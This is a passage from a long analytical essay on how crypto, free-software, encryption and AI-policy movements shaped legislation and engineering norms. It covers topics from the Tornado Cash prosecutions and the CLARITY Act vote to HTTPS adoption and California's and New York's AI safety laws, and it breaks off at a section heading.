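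The companies lost little by accepting controls that they already had. They gained a federal licence, which reassures banks and large customers and is expensive for small rivals to obtain. The law also benefits existing banks, because issuers may not pay interest to holders and so cannot easily compete for deposits. It combines a public purpose that everyone can support with clauses that suit established firms, as Bruce Yandle's theory would predict. Defenders of the law can fairly reply that holders need reserves they can trust. In 2022 TerraUSD, a stablecoin backed by little more than a related token, lost nearly all its value within days.

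### Tornado Cash

The hardest test of the industry's convictions was Tornado Cash, a tool released in 2019 that did what the cypherpunks had wanted and that no bank would deal with. It hides the trail that transactions leave on public ledgers. A user deposits a fixed amount of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, into a shared pool, along with a scrambled version of a secret number. Later, the user submits a mathematical proof from a fresh address, showing that they know the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. The program then pays out and prevents the secret from being used again. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change its main pools, so even they could not stop a withdrawal.

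Both thieves and people with lawful reasons used Tornado Cash. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, said he had used it to hide donations to Ukraine and protect the recipients. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash under sanctions, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said it had been used to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

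Crypto companies split over the sanctions. Circle promptly froze its tokens at the listed addresses, while Coinbase paid for a lawsuit in which six users challenged the sanctions. This was probably largely because the companies had different interests at stake. Circle's product depends on the goodwill of banks and the Treasury, whereas Coinbase risked little by suing and stood to gain from any ruling that narrowed an agency's powers.

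The users won in November 2024, when a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that the unchangeable pools were not property. Sanctions law lets the government block a foreigner's property, and the court reasoned that property must be something a person can own. Nobody can own, control or exclude others from a program that nobody can change. The judges accepted that criminals would benefit, but thought updating the law was Congress's job. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. No court has come closer to accepting the builders' argument that some software is beyond the state's reach. Yet the sanctions had worked fairly well without changing the software, since deposits fell sharply and many websites and companies refused to deal with it.

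The ruling protected the program but not its developers. A Dutch court had already sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. Roman Storm, another founder, went on trial in New York in July 2025. His lawyers argued that he never held anyone's money, and could cite 2019 FinCEN guidance that a supplier of anonymising software is not a money transmitter. Prosecutors replied that Storm and his partners ran the website most people used to reach the pools, profited from it, and carried on after they knew about the North Korean money. On 6 August the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

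Later that month a senior Justice Department official told a crypto audience that writing code without ill intent was not a crime, but the prosecutions continued. In November 2025 a judge sentenced the two developers of Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin privacy tool, to five and four years in prison. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry Storm on the two charges on which the jury had deadlocked. In September 2026 a Washington appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran an older mixing service, Bitcoin Fog (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*). Sterlingov's case was easier for the government because Bitcoin Fog took its customers' coins and sent back others, which made it an ordinary intermediary.

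Crypto businesses supported Storm. Paradigm, an investment firm, gave $1.25 million to his defence, and the non-profit Ethereum Foundation pledged at least $500,000. The House version of the CLARITY Act, the industry's main bill, would also have stated that developers who never control users' money are not money transmitters. But crypto companies spent about fifty times Paradigm's donation on a single Senate race. A legal defence costs less than a campaign, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in commitment, but the industry was probably still more committed to the election.

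### What $130 million seemed to buy in 2024

The industry spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. Its main target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and distrusted crypto. Crypto super PACs spent about $40 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, who won. Fairshake, one of these super PACs, quickly claimed credit, and Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

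Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump won by eleven. He might well have lost even if the crypto industry had spent nothing, though it is possible that its $40 million moved the last two points he needed. The money did not persuade Ohioans of anything about crypto, and the intended audience for the result was in Congress. Fortune (2024) noted that the super PACs' advertisements avoided mentioning crypto, and Semafor's *The year tech started losing* makes the same observation about 2026.

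Congress was friendlier to the industry in 2025. Eighteen Senate Democrats voted for the GENIUS Act, and in July the House passed the CLARITY Act by 294 to 134, with 78 Democrats in favour. Fear of Fairshake could explain some of those votes, but so could a belief that stablecoins needed rules, which many of the same Democrats had held before 2024.

### The Senate's refusal

The CLARITY Act would have divided oversight of crypto between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a far smaller agency that regulates futures markets, and given the CFTC most of the control. Before the vote, Ryan VanGrack of Coinbase argued that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight. According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), critics thought the industry had chosen the weaker regulator to avoid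 scrutiny, which executives denied.

On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to advance the Clarity Act, which needed 60 votes (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). Every Democrat who voted opposed it, as did four Republicans. One of the four, Thom Tillis, changed his vote only for procedural reasons (Davis-Diver, *The Big Crypto Whiff*, 2026), so 50 senators actually supported the bill.

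The software engineer Molly White, a sharp critic of the industry who tracks its political money, gives several reasons for the failure. In January, Coinbase withdrew its support over a clause on stablecoin rewards, and senators cancelled a key vote. Coinbase pays customers for holding stablecoins, which banks saw as a way round the GENIUS Act's ban on interest. By the time senators had a compromise, Trump's financial disclosure had revealed $1.4 billion in crypto profits, and even Democrats who liked crypto wanted stricter ethics rules than Republicans would accept. Two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Jerry Moran, worried that rewards would draw deposits out of the small banks that lend to farmers. In *Issue 110*, White (2026) suspects that a third, Susan Collins, did not want to defend a difficult vote in an election year.

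Republicans blamed Democrats for changing their demands at the last minute. Whichever party was right, the same Congress, facing the same threat of industry spending, passed the GENIUS Act and refused the CLARITY Act. The GENIUS Act gave banks a clause they wanted and reached the Senate before Trump's profits became a scandal. Part of the banking lobby opposed the CLARITY Act, which was also tied to the president's fortune. Money seems to have helped the industry where nobody powerful objected, much as it helped online services in 1996.

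### Brown's return and White's count

Brown ran again in the November 2026 special election for the seat that JD Vance had left to become vice president. Brown won, although crypto super PACs spent more than $40 million to support the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and another $24 million to oppose Brown. Some reports give a lower total, such as the Politico figure of $55 million quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026).

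In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races with crypto or AI super PAC spending that news organisations had called by the morning after the election. The side the super PACs backed had lost nine of them. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Bill Huizenga, whom Fairshake supported, then lost one of the undecided races, in Michigan's fourth district, bringing the total to ten losses in thirteen races. In three of those losses, the money came only from AI groups. Crypto super PACs had spent money in eight of the called races and won only one, in Nebraska, where Fairshake spent about $13.5 million to protect Senator Pete Ricketts, a member of the Banking Committee.

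Fairshake gave a newsletter a very different figure: its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. Both counts can be accurate because most of those races were never in doubt. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separates them:

| Fairshake's races in 2026, primaries included | Won | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
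| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Competitive general elections only | 1 | 4 | 25% |

A committee that supported only candidates who were sure to win would have a 100% win rate without changing any result. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that crypto super PACs spent money on 100 seats, including 26 where they spent nearly identical sums of about $150,000 each. Fairshake's record was far worse when measured by money instead of races, since about half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates.

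The industry can reasonably answer that safe seats are worth having. Their occupants stay in Congress for decades, sit on the committees that write financial law, and remember who helped them. These seats are usually decided in the primary, and crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million of it backing winners. But this argument is about access, which a success rate cannot measure. The CLARITY vote is better evidence. Even Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat who had long championed crypto and had urged her party to support the bill only the day before, voted no.

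The 2026 defeats should be interpreted as cautiously as the 2024 victory. Democrats won both chambers, so some of Fairshake's candidates would have lost whatever it spent, and Husted might have lost by more without the $64 million. The defeats still damage a strategy that relied on frightening legislators. *Crypto CEOs Who Spent the Last Few Years Bootlicking Trump* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Sheila Warren, a former head of an industry group, called the campaign against Brown "boneheaded" in remarks to Politico.

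### Rules without Congress

Agencies have instead given the industry much of what it wanted. Trump's appointees at the SEC dropped the case against Coinbase in February 2025, and the SEC and CFTC have dismissed most of their crypto enforcement actions. The SEC proposed a rule called Regulation Crypto shortly before the September vote and issued an order it calls an innovation exemption after it. The CFTC has sent a proposed rule on crypto markets to the White House for review.

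Such rules are easier to make and undo than statutes. PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) stresses the problem this creates for banks and payment firms, which must decide how much to invest under rules that a new administration or a court could change. Stem cell researchers had the same problem with presidential orders. The CLARITY Act will expire unless the Senate passes it by 3 January 2027, and Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thinks it is unlikely to pass in time. House Democrats are discussing their own bill, with more protection for investors.

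### What remains of the idea

Company interests explain the legislation best. Companies asked for the parts of the movement's programme that they could sell, accepted identity checks and the freezing of tokens with little resistance, and lost when they faced opposition from banks and public dislike of President Trump's crypto fortune. The ideology survives mostly where it did not need companies' agreement: in the Bitcoin software, in the right to hold one's own keys, and in the appeals ruling on Tornado Cash, although Coinbase paid for that case. Trump's pardon of Ross Ulbricht in January 2025 is another example. Ulbricht was serving life for running the Silk Road drug market on Bitcoin. Libertarians had campaigned for his release, Trump had promised it at their party's convention, and no exchange stood to profit.

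The next attempt at a general crypto law should provide a clearer test of how much the ideology influences the companies. If Democrats offer the industry a workable division of authority between the SEC and the CFTC but no protection for developers like Storm, the companies will have to decide whether to accept. If they refuse, the ideology influences them more than their record so far suggests. The companies' comments on early drafts of the GENIUS Act would also help, by showing whether any of them objected to the power to freeze tokens or asked for it.

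## Whether the movements changed how engineers build things

Bitcoin's software still runs without a central operator, whatever crypto companies have conceded in Congress. A movement may therefore have a more lasting effect on how engineers work than on statutes. Engineering norms don't need a legislative majority, and a new president can't revoke them. People disagree about whether ideology has its most lasting effect through these norms, or whether engineers keep a movement's methods only while their employers find them useful. The free software and encryption movements are the best tests because both asked programmers to change their own work.

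### Copyleft and open source

Programmers shared code long before anyone campaigned for it. In *The GNU Project*, Stallman recalls that programmers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had been doing so for years when he arrived in 1971. Companies later began to withhold source code, the readable text that programmers need to change a program, and to make customers promise not to pass on copies. Stallman wanted to restore the old custom, but if he had given his programs away without conditions, a company could have improved them and sold the result while keeping its source code secret. In the *GNU Manifesto*, he therefore announced that GNU would not be in the public domain and that no distributor could stop others from passing it on.

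The General Public License (GPL), which he published in 1989, put this into legal form. Programmers call the method copyleft, and it works as follows:

1. The programmer keeps the copyright, so nobody may copy, change or distribute the program without permission.
2. The licence gives that permission to everyone, for any purpose, including selling copies.
3. Anyone who distributes the program must offer the source code and pass on the same permissions. This also applies to changed versions and to larger programs built around the code.
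4. Anyone who breaks these terms loses the permission. Further distribution is then ordinary copyright infringement, and the programmer can sue.

Copyleft depends on copyright law, although Stallman wrote in the manifesto that anyone who enforces copyright on a program harms society. Without copyright, the GPL's conditions would have little force. Courts have enforced them, beginning with a Munich court in 2004, and no legislature had to act. No government adopted the manifesto's one proposal for legislation, a tax on computer sales to pay for software, which buyers could reduce by donating to projects of their choice.

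In 1998, as the browser company Netscape prepared to publish its source code, a group of programmers began to promote the method to businesses as "open source". They argued that open development produced better software, and left out Stallman's claim that secret software was wrong. The GNU project still complains on its website that the term promotes an "amoral approach to the same field".

Businesses liked the version without the moral argument. Linux, which uses the GPL, now runs Android phones and most of the world's servers, and companies earn money by selling support for free programs, as Stallman had predicted. But the GPL binds only those who distribute a program, so a company can run a modified version on its own servers and keep the changes secret. Many newer projects use licences that have even fewer requirements. The norm of sharing code has proved durable, but it is older than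 the manifesto. Stallman added the obligation to keep shared code shared, which has survived in Linux for more than thirty years but has become less common elsewhere.

### Three refusals by internet engineers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that computers use to exchange data online, and publishes them in numbered documents called RFCs. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and it takes no formal votes. In 1992 David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who had helped lead the internet's design, told a meeting that the IETF's engineers rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". He was speaking during a dispute over whether the internet's own leaders could choose a new basic protocol for everyone else, so governments were not his main target. Still, deciding by rough consensus made it hard for a government to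 get a feature added by persuading a few officials.

RFC 1984 was a response to export controls and key escrow. The IAB and IESG (1996), two committees that oversee the internet's architecture and standards, issued it the same summer the White House announced its key-recovery plan. They argued that if one country could break a system, others soon could too. They added that criminals could encrypt a message privately before sending it through an escrowed system, and that using the escrowed system would help them look innocent. Anyone who held people's signing keys could impersonate them, and a person who regretted a contract could blame the key holder. Apart from a brief mention of privacy, their arguments were about security and commerce.

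The principle was stricter than the protocols that followed. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web connections, became an IETF standard in 1999. It required products to support strong encryption but kept optional weak settings for export. Those settings stayed in software long after the law changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using them. That September, as officials again discussed mandatory escrow, the IESG made RFC 1984 a Best Current Practice. According to the IESG's *Document Action*, the RFC's principles had held up well.

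Wiretapping divided the engineers more. In 1999 an IETF group was designing a protocol for telephone switches that would use the internet, and some members asked whether to include the interception features that many countries required of telephone companies. The IETF's leaders opened a mailing list on the question. Their message included the argument that if somebody had to build these features, the IETF might build them most securely. Nearly 500 people subscribed, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington.

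The IETF decided not to consider wiretapping requirements in its standards. According to RFC 2804 (IETF, 2000), few speakers strongly supported wiretapping features, but many people abstained in a show of hands. The IETF took no moral position because its members did not agree on one. It argued instead that laws vary between countries, that extra functions make a system more complex and therefore less secure, and that people tend to use a tool for purposes its designers never intended.

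The decision kept interception out of the shared standard, but equipment makers built it anyway. In October 2004 Cisco, a large maker of network equipment, published its own design, and the IETF's leaders attached a note explaining why such designs were specific to vendors. Fred Baker, who had signed the refusal as IETF chair, was one of the design's three authors. When someone on a network operators' mailing list recommended the refusal as background reading, Baker (2005), in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*, added a link to the Cisco design. The engineers were right that interception functions could be misused. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used those functions in a Greek mobile network to tap the prime minister's phone.

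Edward Snowden's disclosures prompted the third refusal. In *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations*, by Farrell, Badii and colleagues, the security writer Bruce Schneier recalls being struck by the "indignation in the room" at an IETF meeting in November 2013. Stephen Farrell, who then helped direct the IETF's security work, remembers more than 1,000 emails about a document of a few pages. Most participants agreed with its message, but some objected to making it official policy.

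*Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), also known as RFC 7258, defines mass surveillance as a technical attack whatever its motive, because a protocol cannot distinguish a well-meaning eavesdropper from a criminal. The definition includes lawful monitoring by companies. Since its publication, designers of IETF protocols have had to be able to explain how they considered mass surveillance.

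RFC 7258 had the clearest effect on protocols. Under older versions of TLS, someone who stole a website's private key could often decrypt traffic recorded years before. TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, removed the method that allowed this. In 2016 a banking group had asked the IETF to keep the method, which banks used to inspect traffic on their own networks, but the IETF refused. ETSI, a European standards body, then published a variant that restored the capability, much as Cisco had done with wiretapping. Cryptographers had wanted to remove the old method for years, so the disclosures probably sped up the change more than they caused it.

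### How encryption became ordinary

The IETF cannot make anyone use its protocols. Companies could export strong encryption from January 2000, yet most web pages still travelled unencrypted in 2013. To use HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, a website's owner usually had to buy a certificate, install it and remember to renew it. In a certificate, a trusted company confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site. Privacy International's *Fighting the global crypto wars* describes how campaigners repeatedly pressed companies to encrypt their connections and were told that encryption was inefficient and that consumers did not care.

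No single measure of encrypted traffic covers the whole period. Sandvine, a network-equipment company, estimated it by volume just before and after the disclosures. For later years, browser makers have counted encrypted page loads, which gives higher figures because video makes up so much of the volume.

| Period | What the figure counts | Encrypted share |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2013 | North American traffic at peak hours | About 2% |
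| Early 2014 | North American traffic at peak hours | About 4% |
| 2015 | Pages loaded in Chrome | 30–45%, depending on the device |
| End of 2016 | Pages loaded in Firefox and Chrome | Over half, by some measures |
| Around 2020 | Pages loaded in Chrome | 95–99% |

The Chrome figures for 2015 and 2020 come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), and the 2016 figure comes from the EFF. Page counts need some caution because they depend on how people browse. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, gives the example of two people who read the same nine unencrypted pages from one encrypted search. One opens each page in a new tab, so 10% of that person's page loads are encrypted. The other goes back to the search results after each page, which raises the share to 50%. But the growth is far too large for such habits to explain.

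Free certificates removed one obstacle to encrypting websites. Let's Encrypt, which the EFF started with the browser maker Mozilla and researchers at the University of Michigan, opened to the public in December 2015. A program on the web server asks for a certificate, and Let's Encrypt gives it a random value to publish on the site. If the value appears there, Let's Encrypt takes that as evidence that whoever runs the server controls the site, and issues the certificate. The program renews each certificate automatically before it expires. Helme reports in *The encrypted web is coming* that the encrypted share of Firefox page loads had been growing by about one percentage point every four months and then grew by about one point a month.

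Free certificates cannot explain the whole acceleration, because the largest sites could always afford to buy them. Yet the number of top 100 sites using HTTPS by default rose from 37 in 2016 to 71 in 2017, according to Google's *Say "yes" to HTTPS*. Browser makers and search engines probably influenced these sites more. Google had begun to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results, and in early 2017 Chrome and Firefox started to warn people who typed passwords into unencrypted pages. Chrome labelled all unencrypted pages "Not secure" from 2018, and it now asks users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*).

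A browser maker can therefore set a norm for the whole web. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificates that depend on one common type of authority key. Visitors to sites still using these certificates will see a full-page warning.

End-to-end encryption spread in messaging mostly because companies made it the default, so most of their users never had to choose it or even know about it. It lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, not the company that carries it. PGP had offered this since 1991, but few people took the trouble to use it. Apple built it into iMessage in 2011. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning it on for more than a billion users, with a protocol from a small group led by Moxie Marlinspike, a programmer and privacy advocate. Facebook Messenger began to make it the default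 in December 2023.

### Ideology, disclosures and company interest

Some of this would have happened without Snowden. Google encrypted Gmail by default in January 2010, just after announcing that hackers in China had attacked it, and iMessage also came before the disclosures. But in 2013 companies learned that the NSA had been taking data from unencrypted parts of their networks. Slashdot's *10 Years After Snowden's First Leak, What Have We Learned?* quotes Snowden's lawyer Ben Wizner, who thinks officials would privately say that one main effect of the disclosures was to make big technology companies less cooperative.

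The companies also found that encryption did little harm to their business. According to Justia (2017), the news site CNET told a Google conference that year that it had worried about speed, search ranking and advertising rates before switching to HTTPS, but that all three had improved. HTTPS hides a page from the network operators that carry it but not from the site that serves it, so a company like Google could protect its users and still collect their data.

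The movement's main contribution was to have the software and the people ready. The EFF could help launch a certificate authority, and Marlinspike's group had a working protocol when WhatsApp wanted one. This resembles John Kingdon's account of how a crisis favours people with a finished proposal. Snowden's disclosures also had some connection to the movement's ideology. *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015) quotes his wish to bind people down from mischief "by the chains of cryptography". This sounds much like the cypherpunks, although Rogaway did not know whether Snowden considered himself one.

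### What encryption left untouched

Critics inside the movement doubt that it won much. Privacy International concludes that governments "lost" the 1990s dispute but that campaigners should have pushed companies harder, because businesses built on data rarely want to lock themselves out of it. Ten years after the disclosures, Schneier still thought surveillance was the internet's business model.

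Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, went further in a 2024 talk on "the sins of the 90s". She argued that campaigners had won strong encryption while Washington left companies free to collect personal data, and that the victory had helped the surveillance business grow. Daniel Bernstein, whose lawsuit had challenged the export rules, replied on his blog that October. He questioned whether the victory had caused that growth, since companies did not need strong encryption to watch their customers.

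The dates support Bernstein. In 1994 Netscape introduced cookies, small files that let websites recognise returning visitors. By the late 1990s, while the export controls still applied, the advertising network DoubleClick was using them to track people across sites. Keeping the controls would have left people open to eavesdroppers as well as to companies. Whittaker's case is stronger as a complaint about priorities, because campaigners who spent a decade on encryption had less time for a privacy law. The cryptography Hughes recommended could not replace such a law, because it cannot hide a purchase from the shop.

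Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, blamed his own profession. He argued that cryptography is political because it determines who can do what, and that academics had turned it into a set of puzzles. As evidence, he compared two papers from the early 1980s with similar numbers of citations. David Chaum's paper proposed a way to hide who is writing to whom. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's paper gave encryption a rigorous mathematical definition. Rogaway looked at the ten most-cited papers that cite each one and found that the two groups had no conference or journal in common. The work that followed Chaum's paper discussed social needs but ended up outside the field's main conferences.

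He also denied that cryptography always helps ordinary people. In identity-based encryption, for example, an email address can serve as a person's public key. This is convenient, but a central authority issues everyone's secret key and could read all their messages, so the system amounts to key escrow.

The comparison of citations shows that the field split, but not that political purpose disappeared. Rogaway suggests that it may have moved to researchers who specialise in privacy tools. Programmers outside universities may have kept more of it. In *The moral character of cryptographic work* (2015), a mailing-list post recommending his essay, a contributor to the free operating system Debian wrote that most of its developers already built their values into their work. Academic cryptographers also helped check the design of TLS 1.3, which protects far more people than the cypherpunks' own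 programs did.

### Norms that suited employers

The builders' view explains how these norms began, and the interests view explains which of them spread. Programmers created copyleft, Let's Encrypt and the protocol behind WhatsApp without waiting for the law to change, and companies then adopted the parts that suited them. The best evidence for this is how Google has handled its own browser, Chrome. Google has made Chrome enforce encryption ever more strictly, but in 2024 it dropped its plan to block third-party cookies, which advertisers use to follow people between sites. Safari and Firefox had restricted these cookies years earlier. Google's own income was not the only reason it dropped the plan, since advertisers and the British competition authority had also objected to it.

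Engineering norms have lasted longer than most of the rules that movements won from governments. RFC 1984 is thirty years old and the GPL is thirty-seven, while Bush's limit on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research lasted less than eight years. The practice also outlasts the ideology behind it, as happened with open source.

Google's and Facebook's encryption plans from before June 2013 would show how much Snowden's disclosures changed. If both companies had already set dates for encrypting most of their traffic, Snowden and the movement deserve less credit. WhatsApp's internal discussions from 2013 and 2014 matter even more, because end-to-end encryption meant the company could no longer read its users' messages. If the founders chose it mainly out of conviction, ideology shaped a decision that affected more than a billion people and that company interest alone would not explain.

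## AI movements and the law

Only a few rich companies can train the most capable AI models. People with strong views about AI have therefore mostly had to ask those companies or the government to act, whereas programmers who wanted encryption could write it themselves. Since 2023, several camps have published appeals, and governments have written laws and orders on AI. It is disputed which movement, if any, changed legislation.

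### The camps

The AI safety movement is made up of people and groups who prioritize preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They fear that companies will build systems that nobody can control or that help someone kill on a large scale, and they argue that lawsuits and recalls come too late for such harms. They usually want developers to publish their safeguards, outsiders to test the strongest models, and governments to be able to stop a dangerous release. Many have links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good.

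Campaigners for a pause or ban also fear advanced AI, but they think testing is not enough because nobody yet knows how to control a system far more capable than people. Groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI want governments to halt development until someone knows how.

Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good in itself and that regulation is the main danger. In their view, delay causes deaths that new medicines would have prevented, and rules protect large companies and help China. Their best-known text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, formalised a position that technology executives and anonymous Twitter accounts already held, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

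AI ethics advocates care most about harm from existing systems, such as biased hiring software, police surveillance and the copying of artists' work. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, had left Google after a dispute over a paper critical of AI systems. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, she and her co-authors replied that its signatories worried about imaginary future systems and overlooked harm that companies were already doing.

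Populists on both the left and the right ask who controls AI and who pays for it. They object to higher electricity bills, lost jobs and huge data centres near their homes. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts six factions instead of five. She separates left-wing populists from Trump's supporters, adds a group of pragmatists who work on the text of bills, and includes campaigners for a ban in the wider safety camp.

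AI ethics advocates have the longest legislative record, though they get little attention in arguments about superintelligence. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools, and several American cities have banned police use of face recognition. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts AI in hiring, credit and policing. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before any of the famous open letters on AI, so they could not have shaped its basic design. Negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models, partly under pressure from safety groups and mostly after ChatGPT had made such models famous.

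### Four texts and what came after

| Text | What its signatories or author wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training the strongest models, with a government moratorium if laboratories refused | No laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Global priority for the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | The president of the European Commission quoted it that September, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risk at a British summit in November |
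| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, October 2023 | Faster technology without precaution | President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day in office in January 2025 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A conditional ban on superintelligence | Two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it in September 2026 |

The extinction-risk statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, was a single sentence that proposed no rules. This probably helped it, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign without accepting any obligation. The statement got the subject onto the agenda, the stage of lawmaking where Amenta and colleagues found that protest works best.

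President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained models above a certain amount of computing power. Safety advocates had asked for a similar requirement, but the order lasted less than fifteen months. The office that tests models continued under the next president as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026).

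### California's second attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns against corporate concentration. As a sponsor, the Center's political arm helped to write the bill, which is a much more direct way to influence the law than an open letter.

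In August, Wiener tried to win over critics by dropping the bill's new state agency for advanced AI, its criminal penalties for lying in safety filings, and the attorney general's power to seek penalties for poor safety practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm still opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and a number of academics. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on whether they were used in risky settings.

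Accelerationists celebrated the veto, but they were just one part of the coalition against SB 1047, which included the largest technology companies and senior Democrats. Newsom then asked a panel of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. In June 2025 the panel recommended public disclosure of safety practices, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, along these lines. Its sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project (a newer safety group) and the California arm of the Economic Security Project. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, after legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

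### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblyman and former software engineer, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Encode and other safety groups backed it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Technology lobbyists asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. She instead proposed replacing most of its text with that of California's AI safety law. She signed the act in December after the sponsors accepted a compromise, which lawmakers enacted the next year. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result while asking for a federal law.

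| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, law | RAISE as passed | RAISE after the governor's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose model cost over $100 million to train | Main duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those that spent over $100 million on training | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
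| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In both states, the governor removed the power to keep a dangerous model off the market but kept a duty to disclose. A $1 million fine is trivial for the largest developers, most of which had already promised to publish safety policies. The laws mainly made that voluntary promise legally binding, which has some value because a company can no longer quietly abandon it.

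David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, has accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to capture its regulators. The laws offer little support for this. Bruce Yandle's theory predicts that established firms will get rules that burden newcomers, but both states exempted small developers from the main duties. Anthropic may still have gained, since the laws require its rivals to do what it was already doing. But it endorsed SB 53 only in the last month before it became law, and Wiener and his sponsors had worked on such a bill since early 2024. Without them, California would probably have no law of this kind.

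### Congress and the fight to override the states

Accelerationists and large AI companies have wanted Congress to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing them. Republican governors and state attorneys general objected, as did child-safety campaigners and musicians who feared AI copies of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing the ban, sponsored by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. An attempt to put a similar provision in the annual defence bill failed that autumn. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws.

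In March 2026 Blackburn published her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would override state laws. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists it among seven federal proposals pending in November. The others include a frontier AI bill drafted in the Senate, an AI Kill Switch Act and a bill on reporting incidents. Most would do far less than pause AI development.

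The exception is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The bill follows the main demand of the 2025 statement more closely than any statute in this history has followed a manifesto, but it is unlikely to pass. A writer in the magazine Reason objected that it would make today's AI systems illegal. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

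Safety campaigners may find it easier to get a modest bill passed than to control its details. People drafting one bill described to ethanelasky a system of government-licensed evaluators who would check companies' models. Some of the conditions under discussion would exclude non-profits, or evaluators that took money from donors with a stake in an AI company. Such conditions could bar METR, a well-known non-profit that campaigners trust to test models, from carrying out the inspections they asked for.

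### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable

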